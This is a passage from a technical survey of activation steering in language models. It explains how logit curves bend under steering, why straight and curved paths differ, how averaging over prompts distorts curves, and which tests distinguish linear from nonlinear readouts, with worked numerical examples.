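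The average activations for means between 300 and 700 lay on a curve. The researchers took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and pushed them in a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. When the output's mean reached 500, the output's spread was much too large. Following the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. The researchers conclude that straight pushes fail because they move the activations off the curve.

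Leaving the curve isn't a full explanation, however. Suppose that both end distributions are exactly normal and that the logits are linear. Halfway along the push, each logit is then the average of its values at the two ends:

½ · [−(k − 300)² / 20,000] + ½ · [−(k − 700)² / 20,000] = −(k − 500)² / 20,000 − 2

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the correct spread, the same sliding bell curve as before on a different scale.

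The widening therefore needs another cause. The model's probabilities may fall off too slowly far from the mean. In an exact normal distribution around 300, the logit of 700 is 8 below that of 300, and the logit of 500 is 2 below. If the model's logit for 700 were only 3 below, then at the halfway point the logits of 300 and 700 would both average −1.5 and the logit of 500 would average −2. The baseline condition would fail, so the two ends would be more likely than the middle. The final normalization is a less likely cause, because it enlarges the midpoint of two activations, which would narrow the distribution.

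### What a straight push does to a circle

Days of the week have no highest value. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange them around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A two-dimensional example with made-up numbers illustrates the effect of a straight push. The seven days are equally spaced around a circle, and each day's readout vector points towards that day's position. For an activation on the circle, a day's logit is 5 times the cosine of the angle between the activation and that day's position. Moving the activation straight towards the centre shrinks all seven logits towards zero by the same factor.

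These are the logits of Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday on the way from Monday to Thursday:

| Fraction of the way | Straight path | Path around the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0, 3.1, −1.1, −4.5 | 5.0, 3.1, −1.1, −4.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.6, 2.1, −0.1, −2.1 | 3.9, 4.9, 2.2, −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 1.1, 4.5, 4.5, 1.1 |
| 0.75 | −2.1, −0.1, 2.1, 2.6 | −2.2, 2.2, 4.9, 3.9 |
| 1 | −4.5, −1.1, 3.1, 5.0 | −4.5, −1.1, 3.1, 5.0 |

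Along the straight path, each logit changes linearly, and the logits for Tuesday and Wednesday rise above those for Monday and Thursday. But the path passes close to the centre, where all the days have similar logits. Tuesday and Wednesday each have the highest logit of any day for only 14% of the path, and by a small margin.

If an unrelated word has a constant logit of 2.5, it ranks first from 26% to 74% of the way along the straight path, so the output goes from Monday to the unrelated word to Thursday. Around the circle, the leading day's logit never falls below 4.5, so the unrelated word never ranks first. Skipped days on a straight path therefore don't show that the later layers respond nonlinearly.

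Even if the straight line is extended endlessly in both directions, at most five of the seven days can have the highest logit along it, because the line covers only half the circle as seen from the centre.

### Straight and curved paths compared

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of curved and straight steering paths in a real model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations at the last token position for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then steered from one answer to another along either the curve or a straight line, stopping at 50 points on each path and averaging the results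 over 16 prompts.

To judge the outputs, they also fitted a curve through the unsteered model's average next-token probabilities for each answer. Their score adds up how far the steered probabilities are from that curve over the whole path, so a lower score is better.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
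| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved through the neighbouring values in order on the curved paths, but jumped between non-neighbouring values on the straight paths. Near the middle of the straight paths, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single value. The circle model with linear logits gives this same pattern.

Part of the curved path's advantage comes from how it is constructed, because a curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight paths. The gap was smaller for ages, with R² values of 0.47 and 0.24.

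The main comparison is also flawed because the straight paths replaced the whole activation, while the curved paths replaced only its 64 main dimensions and left the rest as the prompt had set it. Some of the damage on the straight paths may come from losing that information. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) used the same 64 dimensions for both kinds of path, which is fairer. It also proposed a measure that suits the question better, the share of in-between values that rank first at some point on the path.

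The fitted curve may not be the best path either. Oozeer and colleagues trained a network to find paths using the model's output probabilities. Its paths scored better than the straight and fitted ones by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but worse for letters and ages. They caution that their method replaced the whole activation, so this comparison isn't like for like either.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

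*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the same model uses the stretches between the seven weekday averages, which a smooth curve through those averages cannot show. It steered activations around the weekday circle at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The same contrast appeared on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

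The difference fits the earlier finding that plateaus get sharper the more layers a push passes through. Moving around the circle at layer 2 affected layer 28 3.7 times as much between the days as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The average change in the logits across the whole vocabulary also rose and fell seven times around the circle, so the softmax doesn't create the steps.

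Gupta and colleagues tested whether the positions between days represent time of day, with late Monday close to Tuesday. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation halfway to the next day moved the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long push along a late-minus-early direction, with the part along the circle removed, moved it by one to two hours.

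Activations also did not fill the gaps between days when the model was unsure which of two days was meant. As prompts went from firmly naming one day to treating two as equally likely, the activations at layer 28 moved 21–27% of the way towards the centre and mostly stayed in line with one day or the other. Since uncertainty also moves activations inwards, the flattened logits on a straight path look less unnatural. But a straight path between days three apart goes much further in, to a distance from the centre of about 22% of the circle's radius in the two-dimensional model.

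Weekdays are discrete values, so these results may not carry over to attributes that vary continuously, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later work. The model also need not use a circle to calculate. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama handles questions about weekdays and months with ordinary base-10 addition. In that study, steering with directions learned from addition problems moved the model's answer to the intended month on average. Results on single prompts were noisier. Steering worked for most target months on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January".

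## Average curves and the curves of single prompts

Many published steering curves are averages over prompts, and an average can have a shape that no single prompt's curve has. Suppose the logit difference rises by 2 per unit of α on half the prompts and falls by 1 on the other half. The mean curve is a straight line with slope 0.5, but no prompt's curve has that slope, and half of them slope downward.

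### Shapes that averaging creates

Averaging over prompts can turn sudden jumps into a steady rise. Suppose each of five prompts has a logit difference of −2 below some threshold and 2 above it, with thresholds at α = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A sweep over the whole numbers from 0 to 5 gives means of −2, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2, which lie on a straight line. The mean at any α has risen by the height of the jump times the share of prompts whose threshold lies below α. With many prompts, evenly spread thresholds therefore give a ramp, and thresholds clustered around one value give an S-curve.

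*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* reports that about a quarter of its prompts hardly responded at ordinary steering strengths, while a coefficient of 8 shifted the logit difference on almost all of them. The same pattern would appear whether the weakly responding prompts have a high threshold or just a shallow slope.

Averaging can also create a reversal that no single prompt's curve shows. If the logit jumps by 4 at α = 2 for half of the prompts and drops by 4 at α = 6 for the other half, the mean rises by 2 and then returns to its starting value.

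If the mean logit difference bends, at least one prompt's curve must bend too, because the mean of straight lines is a straight line. The mean probability, however, can plateau partway up even when no single prompt's curve does and every prompt's logit difference rises at the same slope. Take two prompts with two candidate tokens each and logit differences of −4 + 2α and −16 + 2α. The target's mean probability climbs to 0.49 by α = 4, is still only 0.51 at α = 6, and reaches 0.99 at α = 10. Mean ranks can mislead even more. If the target ranks first on nine prompts and 20,000th on the tenth, its mean rank is about 2,001.

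### A slope for each prompt

Tan and colleagues introduced the measure that later studies of these differences use. They took 40 datasets, mostly from a large collection of questions that a language model wrote to test political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes such as the wish to avoid being shut down. In some datasets the two options, marked A and B, are always "Yes" and "No". The researchers computed a difference of means from 40% of each dataset, used another 10% to choose the layer, and tested the difference on the remaining half.

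In both of their models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, they recorded D(α), the target letter's logit minus the other letter's, at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line by least squares and called its slope the steerability. The seven coefficients are symmetric about 0 and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

steerability = (1/7) Σ α D(α)

This is a weighted sum, so the steerability of the mean curve equals the mean of the single prompts' steerabilities. The formula gives a slope whether or not the curve is straight. A prompt whose logit difference jumps from −2 to 2 between α = 0.5 and α = 1 has a steerability of 10/7, or about 1.43, the same as a line that rises by 1.43 per unit of α.

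Slopes varied widely within every dataset. For questions about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals, the slopes formed one broad cluster around a high median. Datasets with low medians more often had two clusters. A dataset that tests for a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones also had two. Sometimes the slopes in one of the two clusters were negative. In several datasets, nearly half of the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning the push lowered the target answer's logit relative to the other answer's.

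A new search on the worst datasets found the same best layer as before for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain these failures. The failures also aren't peculiar to one model, since the datasets' average slopes had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen. Tan and colleagues conclude from this correlation that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model. About a third of all prompts were anti-steerable, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Their definition differs slightly because they compare only α = 0 with α = 1, so a curve that rises up to α = 0 and then dips can have a positive fitted slope and still count as anti-steerable. The sycophancy averages from Panickssery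 and colleagues have this shape.

### The effect of the answer's letter

Some of the variation depends on which letter marks the target answer. Tan and colleagues found larger slopes when the target was B on the questions about neutral changes to goals, but when it was A on a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. Slopes were also generally larger when the target option read "Yes". In some datasets, the letter and the option's wording accounted for a large part of the variance between prompts, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

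Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias, to distinguish it from a model's ordinary preference for one letter. Steerability bias changes the slope of the curve, while an ordinary preference shifts the whole curve up or down, which a researcher can correct by subtracting a constant. The bias appeared even though each letter marked the target equally often in the data used to compute the vectors.

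### Predicting the average slope from activations

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for the cause in the activations used to compute d. Each pair of prompts gives two activations, whose difference is Δ, and d is the average of all the Δs. The thesis measures how well the Δs agree by averaging the cosine between each Δ and d. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

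The lengths of the vectors give a rough estimate of the agreement. A typical Δ was about twice as long as d in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the Δs in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with d is the length of d divided by that length. This gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical Δ points about 60 degrees away from d.

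The same lengths may explain some of the small slopes more simply. When the Δs point in different directions, they partly cancel and leave a short d, so α = 1 moves the activations a shorter distance. A dataset's slope may therefore be small per unit of α but not per unit of distance.

In the thesis, steering effects were also larger where the two groups of activations overlapped less along d. In the least steerable datasets the groups overlapped heavily along d, but other directions, found by training classifiers, separated them almost completely. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because each classifier had to separate only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. A flat boundary can separate almost any two groups when each activation has so many more entries than there are activations.

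Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖d‖² / (total variance with the attribute + total variance without it)

In the joy example from the beginning, d is (3, 0), so the numerator is 9. Each group varies in only one entry, with a variance of 1, so the SNR is 9/2, or 4.5.

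Across all combinations of model, dataset and layer, the SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which corresponds to 58% of the variance. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. It was 0.74 after the researchers removed average differences between datasets, and the same when they removed average differences between layers instead. However, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the combinations provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

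The SNR could predict the slope partly because a longer d is a bigger push. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality and belief datasets by correlating the numerator and denominator separately with steerability. The full ratio correlated more strongly than either part alone in all but one model, so the length of d is probably not the whole explanation.

They also simulated activations as sums of a known attribute direction and a random selection of other directions. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed d and the true direction. This suggests that steering fails where the difference of means is a poor estimate of the true direction. But the simulation has a true direction built in, so it can't show that one exists for a behaviour that is hard to steer.

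These measures predict the average slope for a dataset, not the slope for a given prompt. Braun's thesis compared seven ways of building the vector for the same behaviour, with and without instructions, worked examples and an answer letter at the end. The vectors' pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Datasets that responded well to one type of vector usually responded well to the others, but this was much less true of single prompts. For some pairs of methods, the prompts that moved most with one vector tended to move least with the other.

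### What unequal slopes imply about the readout

If the readout is linear, the logit difference between two tokens has the same slope on every prompt, so unequal slopes are evidence against a linear readout even if every curve is straight. Billa attributes the steering effect to the direct path from d through the unembedding. That may explain why the effect differs between concepts, but it can't explain why it differs between prompts, because d is the same for all of them.

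The steerability measure complicates this argument, because it subtracts B from A on some prompts and A from B on others. Suppose that the prompts in the opening example have slopes of 2 when the target is A and −1 when the target is B:

| Target letter | Slope of target minus other | Slope of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 |

The slopes in the middle column have opposite signs, but the push raises A relative to B on every prompt. A linear readout requires only that the two numbers in the last column be equal. If both were 1.5, the steerabilities would be 1.5 and −1.5. Half of the prompts in the dataset would then be anti-steerable, and the slopes would form two clusters with a mean of 0.

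This resembles the least steerable datasets that Tan and colleagues describe. Where the clusters correspond to the two letters, such datasets may fit a linear readout better than the datasets that steer well, even though the least steerable ones look like the clearest evidence against it.

A linear map can't explain the most steerable datasets. In one of them, only 3% of prompts were anti-steerable. If A was the target on about half of the dataset's prompts, the push must have raised A's logit relative to B's on roughly half of them and lowered it on the rest. The later layers must therefore combine the push with each prompt's pairing of letters and options, in a way that is more like multiplication than addition. Each prompt's curve can still be straight, as in the earlier example where the logit difference was the product of two entries.

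For the same reason, no single linear map from layer 12 to the logits could have produced the straight line in Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments, where half of the persona's answers were "Yes" and half were "No".

In a further test, Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. If the readout were linear, these instructions would change the baseline but not the slope. Across datasets, the average slopes with and without the instructions had rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Datasets that steered well without the instructions mostly also steered well with them, but slopes were lower on average with the instructions. The correlations alone don't show that slopes stayed equal, since halving every slope would leave the datasets in the same order.

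### How much the final normalization could explain

Even if everything before the final normalization is linear, slopes can vary somewhat between prompts, because the normalization divides each prompt's logits by the length of that prompt's last activation. In the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, the standard deviation of these lengths was at most 9% of the mean at the steering layer, and smaller after the last layer. Differences in length should therefore make slopes vary by less than about 9%, and they can't change a slope's sign.

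The observed effects vary between prompts by much more than 9%. For the six most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis, the mean effect of a push at α = 1 was between 2.12 and 3.15 logits, depending on how the vector was built, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts were anti-steerable. If the effects follow a normal distribution, these shares put the mean between 1.31 and 0.76 standard deviations above zero, so the standard deviation is between 76% and 132% of the mean. A variation of 9% would account for only about 0.5% to 1.4% of the variance. This estimate is rough, because the lengths come from different models and the effects may not be normally distributed, but a more exact calculation would be unlikely to close such a wide gap.

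The push also changes the divisor, which lowers the slope by g D(0), where g is the proportional rate at which the push lengthens the last activation. With g = 0.02, the slope falls by 0.1 if the target starts 5 logits ahead and rises by 0.1 if it starts 5 behind. To turn a slope of 2.5 negative, the target would have to start more than 125 logits ahead. This effect can reverse slopes that are close to zero, but can't explain why a tenth or more of the prompts move the wrong way in datasets with large average effects.

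### Attribute or answer format

Another possible explanation is that d mixes the attribute with the format of the answer. In the standard method, the two prompts in a pair end in different letters, so each Δ contains a letter difference as well as an attribute difference. Suppose the attribute part is always 1 and the letter part is 3 when the target is A and −3 when it is B. With equal numbers of each, the letter parts cancel and the average, d, is (1, 0). But each Δ is 3.2 times as long as d and has a cosine of only 0.32 with it.

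In this example, the pairs disagree strongly although the attribute has exactly one direction, so low agreement between the Δs is not enough to show that an attribute lacks a single direction. Braun's thesis, however, treats the letter effect as one instance of a general disagreement between pairs, and concludes that many behaviours are too complex for one direction to represent.

In real models, the letter parts may not cancel completely, because the difference between an A activation and a B activation can vary with the question. Any letter part left in d would raise A relative to B on every prompt, which could give the two letters opposite steerabilities even if the logits responded linearly. But it would raise the slope on half of the prompts and lower it equally on the other half, so it can't produce a positive average slope. It also doesn't explain the variance that remains in many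 datasets after accounting for the letter and the wording of the options.

Braun's thesis offers a partial check, because some of its seven prompt types left out the answer letter. In those types, the two prompts in a pair ended in the same question and differed only in earlier instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors were no more reliable overall. The share of anti-steerable prompts was between 29% and 43% for all seven types, so the letter at the end of the standard prompts can't be the main cause.

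The Δs also agreed much more closely when the prompts contained instructions but no answer letter, but this did not make steering more reliable. They probably agreed more partly because every question in a dataset followed the same two contrasting instructions, so all of its pairs shared whatever difference those instructions made. Agreement between pairs can therefore help predict which datasets will steer well when all the vectors are built the same way, but it is a poor way to choose between methods of building them.

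## Tests that tell a linear readout from a nonlinear one

Even a curve from a single prompt usually has several possible explanations. For example, a logit could level off because of the final normalization or because later layers counteract the push. To choose between explanations, a researcher has to repeat the sweep with something held fixed or compare it with a different sweep.

Most of the tests below ask how the last activation moves. If the later layers do nothing, or respond in proportion to the push, it moves in a straight line:

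x(α) = x(0) + αv

Here v is d plus what the later layers add per unit of α. If the later layers' response is not proportional to α, x(α) follows a curve. The tests work best on the logits or logit differences of single prompts.

### Freezing the normalization scale

The final normalization divides x(α) by its length. To remove this effect, divide by the unsteered length H at every α instead. Under RMSNorm, with no constants in the output layer, this needs no new runs:

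frozen logit = measured logit × ‖x(α)‖ / H

Under LayerNorm, the rescaling uses the standard deviation instead of the length and excludes each token's constant. Gemma 2 caps its logits, so the cap is undone before rescaling.

If x(α) moves in a straight line, the frozen logits are straight, even if the measured logits curve. If the frozen logits still bend, the bend arose before the final normalization.

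*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses an exact split to show how much of a change in log-odds comes from the scale. Leaving out the constants, the log-odds are a numerator divided by the scale, so the ratio of the log-odds in two conditions is a numerator factor times a scale factor. Suppose a target starts 3 logits ahead of its rival, and a push raises the numerator from 30 to 70 and the scale H from 10 to 14.1. The numerator factor is 2.33 and the scale factor is 0.71, so the lead grows by a factor of 1.65, to 4.95. The split is of little use if the lead changes sign during the sweep.

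Researchers have frozen the normalization scale mostly to study single components. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* compared its six selected neurons with 100 random ones. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, so the method doesn't find a normalization effect in every neuron.

A more drastic version of the test removes the normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by over 3%. In versions of the model without LayerNorm, ablating the same neurons hardly changed the loss. But ablating them changed the loss by only 0.1% in the ordinary model, so the loss is a weak basis for comparison.

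A bend that survives the test may come from normalization rather than from attention or a neuron, because each later layer also normalizes its input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the scale of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small. As a check that the freezing works, replaying the recorded scales on an undamaged run reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. With the scales frozen, the backup components kept 81% of the growth they had shown when the main circuit was removed, so normalization had not created the effect. In a steering sweep, however, freezing every scale lets the inputs to later layers grow without limit, so at large α those layers may respond in ways they never could in the intact model.

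### Keeping only the direct path

In the second test, a researcher records what each later layer adds to the residual stream at α = 0 and adds the same vectors in the steered runs. The last activation is then x(0) + αd. If the scale is frozen too, each logit is linear in α with slope w(t) · d / H, which the researcher can calculate without a sweep. Billa ranked tokens by nearly the same quantity when applying the logit lens to d.

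Subtracting this line from the full curve, also measured at a frozen scale, gives the later layers' contribution at each α. If the contribution stays at zero, the direct path explains the curve, although later components may still have responded and cancelled one another out. If it grows in proportion to α, the later layers affect the logits, but the logits are still linear in α. If it bends, the later layers are responding nonlinearly, and the α where it bends is where to look for a cause.

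*Small Vectors, Big Effects* ran a version of this test on its trained vectors. It made a vector from the second-to-last layer bypass either the whole last layer or only that layer's attention. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector acted directly on the unembedding and through the last layer's feed-forward part, while attention contributed little. In a second model, the vector kept about 70% of its benefit when it bypassed attention. The test measured accuracy on maths problems, so it shows which routes matter but not whether the response along each route is proportional. The plateau experiments on GPT-2 Large gave more direct evidence about proportionality, since freezing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus.

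### Tokens that swap order twice

The third test needs no intervention beyond the sweep. If the last activation moves in a straight line and the model uses RMSNorm without output constants, any two tokens change order at most once. Three coefficients are therefore enough to rule out a straight line. If one token's logit is higher than another's at the middle coefficient but lower at the other two, the later layers must have responded nonlinearly.

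In a published example, the digit "8" lost first place to "6" and then regained it in a model's answers about Karl Popper's year of birth. Heinzerling and Inui did not set out to run this test, and they recorded the model's answers instead of its logits, so the size of the gaps between the logits is unknown.

Rounding can make two tokens with nearly equal logits swap order. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs, and many of them will be close enough to swap by rounding alone. A researcher should therefore choose the pair in advance or require a clear lead at all three coefficients. In GPT-2, the constants from LayerNorm can also cause a double swap unless the researcher subtracts them first. Finding no double swap is weak evidence of linearity, because two logit curves can bend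 a great deal without crossing twice.

### Pushing two directions at once

When the logit difference is the product of two activation entries, it follows a straight line if only one entry is pushed, so the nonlinearity shows up as a quadratic curve only when both are pushed together.

Write D for the logit difference on one prompt, and keep the layer, positions and strengths the same throughout. The interaction between two pushes is

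D(both pushes) − D(first push) − D(second push) + D(no push)

The interaction between two pushes is the readout D after both pushes, minus D after each push alone, plus D with no push. If the readout is linear, the interaction is zero for every pair of directions. Suppose instead that D is the product of the activation's two entries, and both entries start at 1. Adding 2 to either entry raises D from 1 to 3, and adding 2 to both raises it to 9, so the interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. A threshold can also produce an interaction, because two pushes that are each too weak to switch on a neuron may switch it on together.

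The final normalization also makes pushes interact. Suppose a target token trails a rival by 3 logits, the activation's length H is 10, and two pushes of length 10 are at right angles to each other and to the activation. With the normalization scale frozen, each push would raise the target's logit relative to the rival's by 4. With the scale recomputed as usual, each push alone raises it by 3.71, but both together raise it by 5.89, less than the 7.41 expected if their separate effects added. The test should therefore use logits computed with the scale frozen.

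Overlap between directions can also be mistaken for a nonlinear readout. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between its directions for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. It warns that adding such vectors can cancel or exaggerate their effects. Under a linear readout, though, their effects on any one logit difference add exactly, whatever the angle between them. The angle does change the length of the combined push. Two vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 1.05 in the first case and 1.71 in the second, so the normalization affects the two sums differently.

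In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), vectors that combined several behaviours often had smaller effects than the separate vectors. This is weak evidence of an interaction, because half of the combinations used the mean of the vectors rather than their sum, which reduces each vector's contribution, and because the study measured how often answers matched a behaviour rather than logits.

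The most thorough test of additivity is in Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active directions of a sparse autoencoder, removed random subsets of them from the activation, and measured the model's response to 384 subsets. They fitted a sum of 16 separate effects to 256 of these responses, then calculated the share of the variance in the remaining responses that the sum did not explain. If the response were linear in the activation, this share would be exactly zero, because a model without random sampling has no noise in its responses.

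The median share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B it was about 0.02, but it rose to 0.12 when the researchers replaced the 16 directions with rotated ones that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The same later layers can therefore look nearly additive or clearly nonadditive depending on which directions a researcher combines.

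The share was lower in late layers than in early layers in eight of nine comparisons. The same was true for the rotated directions, also in eight of nine, so part of the decline is probably because fewer layers are left to respond.

Ma and colleagues also tested steering directly, by adding combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B while it answered 1,400 exam questions. The sum of the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding a term for each pair of directions cut this to 39%. The effects therefore aren't additive, but the result doesn't show where in the model the nonlinearity arises. The later layers and the final normalization could both contribute, as could the softmax if the response was measured in probabilities.

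### Opposite signs and random directions

Reversing the sign of α takes little compute and detects many one-sided effects. If the logits are linear in α, pushes of α and −α change the logit difference by equal and opposite amounts. A neuron that switches on only in the positive direction breaks this symmetry. The test can still miss strong curvature, because an S-curve centred on α = 0 has the same symmetry.

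Normalization alone can make opposite pushes of equal length change the logit difference by different amounts. In the example where the target starts 3 logits behind, a push of length 10 raises the difference by 3.71, while the opposite push lowers it by only 1.95. With the normalization scale frozen, both changes are 4.

Under RMSNorm, the limits that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for positive and negative pushes are exact opposites, so the tokens at one end of a sweep should appear in reverse order at the other. If they do, the push has probably outweighed the prompt. The reversal doesn't test whether the readout is linear, because the limits don't depend on how nonlinear the later layers are.

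*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* reports that adding one combined vector increased short-sighted answers more than the separate vector did, but subtracting the same combined vector also raised them above the unsteered level. If logits are linear, adding and subtracting a vector can't both raise the same logit difference on a single prompt. Over many prompts, both can still raise the share of short-sighted answers if the slope is positive on some prompts and negative on others, so the result should be checked on single prompts.

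A researcher can separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the push's size by replacing d with random directions and keeping the length, layer and positions the same. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given readout vector, so under a linear readout, the slopes should be small, some positive and some negative. But the push still makes the activation longer. In the example, a random push of length 10 that left the numerators unchanged would move the target from 3 logits behind to 2.12. Without a control, a researcher might mistake this gain of 0.88 for an effect of the attribute.

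*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires three results for a causal claim, with the push set to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. The target concept's direction must raise the target's log-probability relative to a control concept's, the control concept's direction must reverse that change, and random directions must not produce it. *CBMAS* (2026) records the logit difference, probability difference and rank over a sweep, and compares its direction with a random one and with one at right angles to it. A direction at right angles to d isn't necessarily neutral, though, since it can still overlap with the target's readout vector.

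*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shows that a random push can have little effect. The experiment used pairs of prompts that requested different tools, and split the difference between their last-token activations into a part along the steering direction and a remainder. At 29 layers across five models, a random vector as long as the first part changed the original logit difference by at most 8.8%, and the first part had a larger effect at every one of these layers. The remainder also had a substantial effect, but its length was not matched to the other vectors, so the comparison can't show which part had more effect relative to its length.

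Random vectors are a weak control because they mostly point in directions along which ordinary activations hardly vary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's strictest baseline instead used averaged differences between randomly paired activations. They also gradually rotated their difference-of-means directions towards random ones, and the exponent p, which measures how much sooner a pure direction breaks a plateau than a mixture does, fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This gradual decline is more convincing than a comparison of two extremes because it is unlikely to depend on one badly chosen control.

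### Curvature over the range of ordinary text

None of these tests shows how much nonlinearity matters for ordinary text. To find out, a researcher can measure the position q along d on a large sample of texts, find the range that holds the middle 90% of values, and choose values of α that keep the pushed activation inside it. A simple measure of curvature over that range is the largest gap between the curve and the straight line joining its ends, divided by the total rise.

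For the curve α − α²/20, this measure is 1.3% between α = 0 and 1, but 17% between 0 and 8. The readout is therefore linear for most purposes if ordinary text covers only the shorter range, but not if it covers the longer one.

A sample with few joyful texts will give too narrow a range along a joy direction, and almost any smooth curve will look linear over that range. Ma and colleagues found that halving the contributions they removed made the response more additive in eight of nine settings, as expected for a smaller change. Even a bend inside the range may not occur on real text if the pushed activation is unusual in other respects.

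### Matching shapes to tests

The table lists the main explanations for each shape seen on a single prompt. For rows about a raw logit, the first step is to plot a logit difference.

| Shape | Compatible mechanisms | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Direct path; later layers responding in proportion; a curved response seen over a short range | Keep only the direct path to find the later layers' share; measure curvature over the range of ordinary text; push two directions at once |
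| Levelling off | Softmax, if the plot shows probability; final normalization; later layers that increasingly oppose the push | Plot the logit difference, then freeze the scale |
| Rise and fall in probability only | A token with a higher slope overtaking the target; final normalization; later layers that favour a rival | Find the rival that gains and freeze the scale: straight logits leave competition as the cause |
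| Rise and fall in the raw logit | A shift shared by all tokens; final normalization; opposition from later layers | Plot the logit difference, freeze the scale, then keep only the direct path |
| Flat, then steep | Softmax, if the plot shows probability; a later threshold; opposition that reaches its limit | Plot the logit difference, then subtract the direct path to see whether the later layers cancel it at first |

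### From a curve to a conclusion

Suppose that a researcher pushes a middle-layer activation along a joy direction of length 1 in a model with RMSNorm and no output constants. On one prompt, the logit of "happy" rises and then falls. The made-up numbers below give this curve, the logit of "tired", and two of the tests:

| α | "Happy", measured | "Tired", measured | "Happy", scale frozen | "Happy", direct path only, scale frozen |
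|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 3.54 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.63 | 2.04 | 4 | 10 |

The logit difference between the two tokens also rises and falls, from −3 to 0.71 and back to −0.41, so a shift shared by all tokens can't explain the reversal. "Happy" has the higher logit at α = 10 and the lower one at 0 and 20. The order of the two tokens therefore changes twice, which rules out a last activation that moves in a straight line.

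The frozen logits rise by 2 at each of the first two steps, so the normalization accounts for all of the slowing in the measured curve up to α = 10. After that, the frozen logit falls by 0.2 per unit of α while the direct path still adds 0.4, so the later layers must be subtracting 0.6 per unit. With steps of 5, the researcher can't tell whether this effect starts suddenly at 10 or gradually soon after, and should add coefficients between 10 and 15.

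The researcher then makes pushes of length 20 along random directions. If these pushes also lower the frozen logit of "happy" by about 6, the later layers are reacting to the size of the push. If they hardly change it, the opposition is specific to the joy direction.

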